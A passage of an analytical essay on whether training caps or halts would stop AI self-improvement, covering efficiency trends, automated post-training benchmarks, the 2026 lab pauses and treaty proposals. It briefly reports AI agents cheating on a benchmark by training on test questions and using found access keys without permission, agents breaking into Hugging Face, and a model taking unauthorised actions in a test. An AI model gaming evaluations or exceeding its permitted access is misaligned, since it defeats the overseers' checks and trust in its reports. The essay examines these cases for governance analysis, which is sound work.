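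OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

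This can't be converted into a rate of training efficiency, because a larger run lowers the loss even if the methods stay the same, and OpenAI's chart shows only dates. Raschka would have liked it to show computing power. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers an ordinary explanation for most of the jump. According to the post, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years' worth of human research at once, and scaled up with computing power it already had. If so, a good part of the acceleration came from larger runs, which a cap would forbid.

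Part of the break in the trend may also not be real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much computing power its old and new methods need to reach the same loss.

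### Whether better methods help small runs

The catch-up calculation assumes that better methods help a run of 10^24 operations as much as they help a larger one. But some methods are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger share of computing power in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of past progress came from such methods.

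The researchers took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, swapped out one modern component at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold. The study behind the threefold figure had found a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

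Scale could explain most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the largest with 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the curves gives a ratio of about 77 at the size of 2017's notable models. At the size of 2023's, the LSTM would need 352 times as much computing as even an older version of the transformer. In the full reconstruction, efficiency improves 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that improvement comes from two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The extrapolation is long, and the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled.

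A cap of 10^24 is about 77 times the size that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023's notable models, so runs at the cap would keep the full benefit of the transformer, but that benefit would stop growing. The computing used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, and each increase added to the benefit of earlier discoveries. This can look like steady progress even when nobody has found anything new. In one illustration from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs and nothing compared with ordinary transformers. Under a fixed cap, only new discoveries would improve efficiency, so progress might come in rare jumps with slow stretches between them.

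Writers at Epoch AI and elsewhere have used this finding to argue against an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson agrees with the direction of the argument but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare their new methods with fairly recent ones. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the run had stayed at the 2025 size of 10^25, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. The two gains are close because the run only tripled in size.

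That reassurance applies to holding runs at their present size, but the cap in this example makes them a thousand times smaller. If methods that tripled training efficiency each year at the largest scale only doubled it at 10^24, small runs would need 10 years to catch up instead of 6.3.

Better data may favour small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

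Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to absorb a lot of mediocre text. So this source of progress could be stronger below a cap than above it. They also pass on AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by testing different data. During a halt, the large existing models could also write or filter the text for small runs. Patel and Han did not test how far such synthetic data can help.

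Actual models provide the best evidence that efficiency gains reach runs near the cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, outperformed the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute. Just matching GPT-4 with that much compute would have meant that efficiency rose a little less than threefold a year, so the actual increase was faster. DeepSeek-V3's training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, only about three times the cap.

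Magic's *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from a small AI company, describes a more recent run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, using about a fiftieth of the computation. The run stayed below the cap, at around 1.5 × 10^23 operations, which is about half of what OpenAI's GPT-3 needed in 2020. It cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, slightly above the cap, beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. The best closed models are stronger than the open ones, so there was still a gap between them and Magic's model.

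The table shows how long runs at 10^24 would take to match a 10^27 model at each of these rates.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Basis | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han: public methods and data in small runs | 10.9 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues: reconstruction of 2012 to 2023 | 9.3 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI: many published models, rounded | 6.3 |
| 4.5-fold | *What's going on with AI progress and trends*: includes post-training and scaffolds | 4.6 |
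| 10-fold | Rumours that Davidson mentions | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | MIRI: cheaper models catching up on benchmarks | 1.7 |

The middle rates in the table seem the most believable. The slowest are hard to accept for a skilled laboratory, given the results from DeepSeek-V3 and Magic, and the 60-fold figure probably includes much besides better pretraining. A government that capped training runs at a thousandth the size of the largest existing run could reasonably expect three to six years before runs under the cap caught up with it, or less if automation had already made research much faster.

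### Further training of existing large models

Post-training starts from the model that is already best at AI research, so it doesn't have to match that model's ability first. To improve the model further, a laboratory collects tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program faster or training a small model to reach a target. It can then train the model on those tasks with reinforcement learning, or fine-tune it on records of its successful attempts.

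*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) applies this to post-training itself. RSI-Dojo generates tasks in which an agent must post-train a model. The model that runs the agent then trains on records of the agent's work. A laboratory could repeat this with each improved agent, creating a small self-improvement loop without new pretraining.

OpenAI's models show how much post-training can add. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning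 models.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and labs began to focus on reinforcement learning.

This is the closest thing to an experiment in halting pretraining improvements while allowing everything else, and it suggests that progress can continue for years. But OpenAI still trained new base models in that period, and laboratories greatly increased the computing they spent on reinforcement learning, which a cap would limit. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica describes a resulting worry at Anthropic that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories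 a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

A cap would restrict post-training more for larger models. For the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning took about 1% as much computing as pretraining. For a model pretrained with 10^27 operations, 1% is 10^25, ten times the cap. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six more. For a model with a trillion active weights, the cap of 10^24 operations would therefore allow about 125 billion tokens, or 1.25 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. That is probably enough to teach specific research skills, though perhaps not to improve the model's judgement across the whole field.

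Reinforcement learning is also an inefficient way to learn. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that it gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may provide a single score at the end of a long attempt. Research tasks are among the longest, so the problem is worst for research ability, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement. But a cap that counted each round of post-training separately would do little to restrict reinforcement learning, because a laboratory could run another round.

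Post-training can also increase the compute each AI researcher uses. The first reasoning models got much of their benefit from thinking longer, about 30 times as long in one example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with substantially higher running costs. If the better researcher needs 30 times as many tokens for each task, the same chips can complete only a thirtieth as many tasks, so research effort rises by less than the test scores suggest.

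The 2025 estimates allow a rough guess at φ for this route. If all software progress is 4.5-fold a year and pretraining accounts for threefold, other improvements account for the remaining 1.5-fold. If the existing model benefits only from those other improvements, φ is ln(1.5)/ln(4.5), or about 0.27. If pretraining accounts for only twofold, φ is about 0.54. The central estimates of r put the threshold for φ between 0.53 and 0.83, so post-training might raise φ under a threshold halt to the low end of that range, though probably not far past it. This guess treats a gain in equivalent training compute as an equal gain in research effort. It also already includes gains from scaffolds and other software around the model, so adding them separately would count them twice.

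### What automated post-training has achieved

For post-training to be part of recursive self-improvement, AI systems have to do it themselves. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether they can by giving an agent a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on a single H100 chip. The agent finds the data, chooses a method, runs the training and checks the result. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models.

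Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The model's official version scored lower. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they found to generate training data without permission. Anyone who let agents improve their own successors would have to check for this cheating.

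By November, the agents had improved. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average (%) | Function calls (BFCL) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | 0 | 21.1 | 0.4 |
| Post-trained by a GPT-5.5 agent | 27.5 | 46.0 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
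| Post-trained by a GPT-5.6 Sol agent | 36.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 13.6 |
| Official version | 44.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 49.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 79% of the official developers' improvement, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5. It did very well on function calls, where a program can check the answer, and poorly on open-ended requests, which are harder to score. Other groups have raised scores with better scaffolds. *RSI-Dojo* lists one that keeps a tree of alternative ways to prepare the data and another that divides the work into fixed stages. So scaffold improvements can also produce better weights under a threshold halt, while a strict halt would prevent this.

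Ten hours on one H100 is at most about 4 × 10^19 operations. A cap of 10^24 would allow roughly 25,000 times as much, so the test is weak evidence of what a laboratory could do with all the compute the rule permits. The task was also easier, because the agents were using widely known methods to bring a small model up to a standard people had already reached. During a halt, they would have to improve the best existing model beyond where its developers left it, and none of these results show an agent doing that.

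### The pauses of summer 2026

Two laboratories have tried partial halts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company's pause in reinforcement learning had lasted two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued in order to check the models' behaviour and the company's safeguards. This arrangement resembles a threshold halt on post-training, except that OpenAI chose the threshold and could change it at any time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety.

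OpenAI's two reasons were that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an upcoming model called Astra seemed likely to have critical hacking abilities. Right after the break-in, the company also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. This briefly went further than a training halt would, because it restricted the automated researchers themselves. OpenAI then resumed the work piece by piece under stricter isolation.

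Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue a score in ways its developers didn't intend.

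The pauses show that a laboratory can stop one stage of training while continuing the rest of its research, and that a company may consider post-training the most dangerous stage. A cap based on the size of runs, however, would mainly affect pretraining. The pauses can't show whether other companies would follow a common rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping development, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of one-off decisions.

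The pauses are even weaker evidence about compounding. Neither announcement included figures for research output before, during and after the pause, and both companies were rebuilding their security at the same time. Two weeks is also too short for compounding to show clearly. If training efficiency triples every year, it improves by only about 4% in two weeks. Even in the worked example, software after two weeks would be only 2% further ahead with a φ of 0.5 than with a φ of zero. After three months, the difference would be 59%.

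## Research findings that accumulate until training resumes

During a halt, people and automated researchers could keep finding better ways to train large models, although nobody could use them yet. Under the argument that a halt prevents compounding, these findings are harmless because they don't make any researcher more capable. Once training resumes, however, they can be used to train more capable automated researchers. How useful the findings are by then depends on how much researchers can learn about training while the rules forbid most of it.

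### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A strict halt would forbid training experiments and a threshold halt would allow only small ones, but both would leave a very large amount of research labour available. If that labour can substitute for computing power, for example by designing better experiments or rejecting weak ideas before testing them, findings could still accumulate quickly.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of computing. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the amount of computing caps research effort however many researchers are added.

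Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how AI companies spend their money. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The basic equation is:

ln(research computing / staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of computing)

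The first version of the equation gave a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing. But it treats a given amount of computing as equally useful however large the leading models are. If researchers need to test ideas at close to full size, each useful experiment gets more expensive as models grow. The second version counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. By that measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and σ came out at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means extra researchers add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

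Neither result is reliable. The only figure for research computing came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. If the first version were right, accounting for model size should have left σ about the same, but it didn't.

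Under a strict halt, the value of σ matters a great deal. Suppose labour and computing matter equally at the start and the halt removes all the computing. If σ is 2.58, research effort falls to about a third of its former level by the same formula, and tripling the number of researchers would restore it. If σ is near zero, research on training methods stops. The halt would then leave almost no store of findings, but it might also have been unnecessary, because Whitfill and Wu show that when labour and computing are complements, software can't produce an explosion on fixed hardware unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider that fairly implausible.

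A threshold halt falls in between. In Whitfill and Wu's example, researchers who can accurately predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth as large can run a thousand times as many experiments. The cap of 10^24 operations considered earlier is a thousandth of a 10^27 run, so the value of the accumulated findings would depend on whether predictions are accurate across a thousandfold difference in size. If hardware kept growing and the first run after the halt used 10^29 operations, researchers would have to predict results at 100,000 times the size of their largest experiments.

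In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed that progress in algorithms depends only on computing power for experiments. In their model, halving the growth of computing power eventually halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's projections of its own spending, they forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

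Under the same model, a million automated researchers would find nothing new about training during a halt if they couldn't run experiments. With a constant supply of experiments, progress would continue but slow down, as it does with a fixed workforce in the growth model. But Whitfill and colleagues chose the assumption partly for simplicity, and they say it excludes a software-only explosion from the start. Their evidence, from two families of open models, supports a steady relationship between training compute and time horizons but doesn't test whether labour matters. Time horizons have since begun doubling about twice as fast, while growth in the world's AI chips has, if anything, slowed. Strict proportionality can't easily explain that unless the laboratories greatly increased the share of chips they use for research.

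### How well agents improve a training program

In July 2026, METR tested how much agents can improve training when they are free to run experiments. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used a model to estimate the work behind each record. It concluded, very roughly, that making training another 1% faster took 16 hours of skilled work, worth about $2,500.

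METR then started six models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress, and both fall below $200 if another 1% costs a human only $1,000.

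The agents in METR's test could run experiments that a strict halt would forbid, yet they added little to what people had found. Laboratories have already worked on their training methods for years, so the findings that accumulate during a halt would come from hard problems like the one in this test, not from easily improved code like that behind Anthropic's 52-fold speedup. However, companies have released stronger models since the test, and METR measured only agents working alone, so the result may understate what people and agents can do together.

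The two contributors also had a different view of what limits progress. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. This suggests people could make a good deal of progress with few experiments, at least on a model that trains in two minutes, while the agents of mid-2026 depended on trial and error.

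### Why small-scale results may not carry over

A method can pass a small test for reasons, such as luck, that have nothing to do with how it would perform on large models. When agents try hundreds of variations and training times fluctuate, some variations look better by chance. When METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times, all the progress that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had seemed to make disappeared.

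Other methods work only on the test. GPT-5.5 saved time by freezing part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the contest's target. That helps when the target loss is known, but it offers little guidance for a three-month run whose final loss nobody knows. The contest's maintainer would have rejected this change as brittle, but would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas. Those ideas accounted for 50 to 60% of the agents' speedup, though the maintainer described most of them as "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

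Some methods may work better on small models than on large ones. Patel and Han suspect this is true of careful data selection. Whitfill and Wu note that methods suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, and that a fuller model would account for this by letting the value of old methods decline as training runs grow. Researchers may also discard a method whose benefit grows with scale because the benefit is too slight to detect in a small experiment.

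The gains from separate methods may not add up when the methods are used together. Two changes that both make training more stable partly fix the same problem, so the second helps less once the first is in place. Other changes need conflicting settings. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was well below what the separate gains suggested.

Suppose researchers accumulate 100 methods, each of which makes training 5% more efficient in small tests. If these gains multiply, the total is a 131-fold gain. If half of the methods do nothing at full size, the gain falls to about 11-fold. If the rest overlap as much as the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, it falls to about fivefold. The 50% failure rate is hypothetical, and there seems to be no published record of how often small-scale results fail in large runs. METR notes that a laboratory may not know how well a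 new pretraining method works on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on computing.

Some small-scale discoveries do work at large scale. Large-scale developers have widely adopted Muon, a method for adjusting weights during training that was invented for the NanoGPT contest. Methods for post-training or running a model more efficiently are also easier to check. The accumulated findings would therefore be valuable, but when training resumed nobody would know exactly which ones worked. A laboratory with many chips and automated researchers might find out in weeks or months, a short time compared with a halt of several years.

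### What happens when laboratories use the store

In the worked example, three years of work by researchers who never improve makes training methods 306 times as efficient. If all of that gain carries over to large runs, a laboratory could train a model as good as the old one with 1/306 of the computing, so a run that once took 100 days would take about eight hours. Or it could use the same amount of computing as before to train a model that would previously have needed 306 times as much. Either way, it could replace its frozen researchers and improve the new ones whenever they made a discovery.

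By the end of the third year, the fixed researchers are making progress at about 0.6 times the pace before automation. If research effort then rises in step with software, as it does in a closed loop, progress jumps to 18 times the pre-automation pace. The table shows what would happen if fewer of the stored findings worked, with time counted from when training resumes.

| Stored gain that works in large runs | Pace when training resumes, compared with the old one | Time until software becomes infinite in the model |
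|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 11 months |
| 17-fold | 13 times | 8 months |
| 306-fold | 18 times | 6 months |

With no halt, the model also takes 11 months to reach this point. With a three-year halt followed by full use of the stored findings, it takes 42 months. The halt therefore postpones the explosion by 31 months, and the stored findings shorten the delay by only five months. But people would have about half as long to react once the explosion began. In this example, the halt pauses the loop but doesn't end it. Three years of slowing research bring software to a level that the uninterrupted loop would have reached in less than five months, and improvement compounds as before once training resumes.

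The figure of 306 doesn't account for the ban on training experiments, so it isn't a forecast. The table also leaves out the time the laboratory would need to test the methods and train the new model.

With the weaker loop considered earlier (r = 0.4), software improves about 18-fold during the same three years. Using the accumulated findings then raises the pace of progress from about 0.5 to 0.8 times the old pace, after which it slows again. Models' capabilities would jump suddenly, but there would be no explosion.

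People worried about such jumps before AI did much research. In the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Writers on the subject call the unused potential that builds up during a pause an overhang. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, stored software efficiency is the overhang that most affects how fast AI would then take off.

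### The "dry tinder" objection

The most developed version of this objection concerns *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. Companies could still train models by approved methods, so the plan isn't a training halt. But it raises the same question because it would hold back dangerous software progress while hardware kept growing.

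In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, also from July 2026, Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Part of the wood represents new algorithms, which companies could research but would have to publish. An international body would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use, but anyone who broke the agreement could use all the banned ones almost at once.

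The rest comes from hardware. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, guessed in an August interview with Lawfare that it would be about three times as fast. The table shows how long an explosion would take under each estimate if it would have taken a year in 2030.

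| Agreement collapses in | Growth in computing | At 3 times as fast per tenfold | At 5 times as fast per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 4 to 5 days | 14 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe. As one reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied on the forum LessWrong, more chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to show a result. Making a year of progress in a day would require overcoming nearly every such delay immediately. Still, even a six-week intelligence explosion would leave governments very little time to respond.

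The stored algorithms and hardware would also make the agreement less stable. Davidson points out that the number of companies and countries able to start a rapid intelligence explosion would grow throughout the 2030s. If one of them could secretly reach superintelligence in a week, it might gain a permanent advantage over the others. Each would therefore have a reason to defect, and a further reason if it feared a rival was about to defect.

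How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson reasons that if an intelligence explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly have killed everyone, making it faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, a pause that builds up a hundred times as much hardware could cause one. The same is true of a training halt if r is too low for a runaway loop on the hardware of the time.

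### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which would let the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres if their agreement collapses. Kokotajlo described two ways to do this. The data centres could have kill switches that both governments control. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's. According to Davidson, the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working.

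Both countries would keep the data centres they had before the deal, so if it collapsed they would have roughly the hardware they started with. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could work without this fail-safe, a prepared way to destroy the chips, but would be riskier. In a crisis, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and he thinks the fail-safe would be less likely to lead to a world war.

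Davidson doubts that an agreement enforced by inspections would work. If an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors who need several days to notice it would be too late. A country that broke the agreement could also copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. The country might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the inspection equipment.

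Destroying the chips might also take too long, because the country could have secretly disabled the kill switches or sent troops to defend its data centres. A third power would make the arrangement harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's hardware.

Davidson most doubts that a government would enforce the deal. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage the injured side from enforcing the deal, since destroying its rival's data centres would mean losing its own. To stop the rival from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and the new robot-run industries, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because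 in the scenario it has more than half as much computing as the United States by 2040 but would have only a tenth as much if both went back to their old data centres.

Kokotajlo's crude safeguard partly answers this last doubt. If each side could easily capture the other's data centres, the owners would probably destroy their own chips to stop the enemy from taking them, and nobody would need to order an attack that destroyed both sides' hardware. But this wouldn't help against a secret violation, because it depends on armies moving in an open conflict. To fix this, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval once they detect a violation, but few governments seem likely to accept that.

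Even if all of this worked, it would remove only the hardware, and nobody can destroy a widely published algorithm. If methods accumulated during the halt had made training 306 times as efficient, a country that lost 99% of its chips could still train better models than it could before the deal. The AI Futures Project therefore wants regulators to slow research on algorithms too. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic expected bureaucracy and weak enforcement to limit the slowdown to about a factor of two.

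Davidson tentatively prefers to start instead by stopping hardware growth and letting companies adopt better software gradually. Companies would use new methods as they went along, so no large store of unused ones would build up. Adding hardware later would also be easier than persuading people to destroy it. The drawbacks are that secret projects can steal software more easily than chips, and that AI which improves through hardware is probably safer, since its developers can keep it reasoning in text that people can read. One of *Plan A*'s authors suggests, as further work, exploring a version that limits computing instead of algorithms, and says it would be easier to enforce.

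### Why a temporary halt might still be worth having

A store of findings is dangerous only if someone can suddenly use it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that an overhang doesn't matter if the limit on training is stable and nobody can evade it. Those conditions are hard to maintain for many years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the AI 2040 plan's creators estimate about a 48% chance that their deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, or 18% over three years. A longer halt therefore builds up a larger store of findings and is more likely to end unplanned.

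Even if every stored method works, the three-year halt in the worked example still delays the explosion by more than two and a half years. The extra time matters if, as Kokotajlo argues in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take more than a few months. A capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal some failures until it was too late to act, and developers might have to stop and redo their training several times.

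Safety research would also accumulate during a halt. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve the problem in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast, plausibly could in a few years. How much AI could help depends on when the halt begins. The models of late 2026 still needed people to direct their research, so they would help much less than the models Kokotajlo has in mind, though his would also be more dangerous to run.

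Some doubt that the extra research will help. Belrose argued that safety researchers learn mainly from working with real models, and a strict halt would forbid many of their experiments too. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks that people working on the problem with AI are likely to settle on wrong answers. Untested safety methods, like untested training methods, may also fail on larger models. The consequences are worse for safety methods because they can fail without anyone noticing, while a failed training method wastes computing and is soon noticed by the laboratory.

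Governments could reduce the danger by letting training resume in stages. If they believed that the stored methods made training 306 times more efficient, they could first limit new runs to about 3 × 10^24 operations, which would produce models about as capable as the old ones trained with 10^27. If some of the methods failed, the new models would be weaker than expected, and researchers would learn how much the methods helped before anyone trained something more powerful. Governments could then raise the limit step by step and stop whenever a model failed a safety test.

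*AI 2040* makes a similar proposal that uses a limit on capabilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that both countries would raise the limit together, then pause for about ten years once AI matched the top human experts. Rodriguez and Cox add that the pause could continue indefinitely if the safety problem remained unsolved by then.

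A plan to introduce the methods developed during the halt a few at a time works only if the halt ends by agreement. If the halt collapses or a laboratory defects, nobody can make laboratories follow the plan.

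## What a halt would have to forbid to break the loop

AI could keep improving during a halt through better scaffolds, more copies, small training runs, post-training and stored findings, and proposals for slowing AI development differ in which of these five routes they close. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict AI research as well as training. Aaron Scher, its first author, also argues that nobody can put an upper limit on what a frozen model could do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would let training continue under joint American and Chinese control, and one of its authors has suggested a variant that limits chips.

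Two other proposals apply after training, when a model starts doing research. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres.

In the table, "narrowed" means that a rule limits or slows a route without closing it.

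| Rule | Better scaffolds | More copies | Small runs | Post-training | Stored findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict halt | open | open | closed | closed | narrowed |
| Threshold halt at 10^24 operations | open | open | open | narrowed | open |
| November 2025 draft treaty | unclear | narrowed | narrowed | narrowed | mostly closed |
| *AI 2040* | narrowed | open | narrowed | narrowed | open |
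| Limits on chips alone | open | narrowed | narrowed | narrowed | little to store |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | open | open | delayed | delayed | little to store |
| Pause on research workloads | closed during the pause | closed during the pause | closed during the pause | closed during the pause | narrowed |

Only the first three rules ban new frontier training. Under the others, laboratories can still train better automated researchers, at least between pauses, so the question is how much each rule slows them down.

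### The November 2025 draft treaty

Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could see all the code and data. Smaller runs would need no approval. The limits would also cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and all further training of models that existed before the treaty would count as post-training.

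For a model with a trillion active weights, the post-training cap allows about 125,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each. The cap applies to each run, so a laboratory could try to do several, but the inspectors could refuse. They could not block runs below 10^22 operations, or about 12,500 such attempts. Post-training would therefore still be a possible route to self-improvement, though a much more limited one than under a plain threshold halt.

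For small runs, the most important rule is a list of approved methods. Inspectors would check that every run in the supervised range uses only methods on the list. A run of 10^24 operations can't produce a model that matches older, larger ones unless training methods improve, so a fixed list would keep small runs behind for as long as it was enforced. A new method in the code would also be evidence that someone had done banned research.

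Scher and colleagues would ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on better AI chips, on training spread across scattered data centres, and on kinds of AI other than machine learning. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

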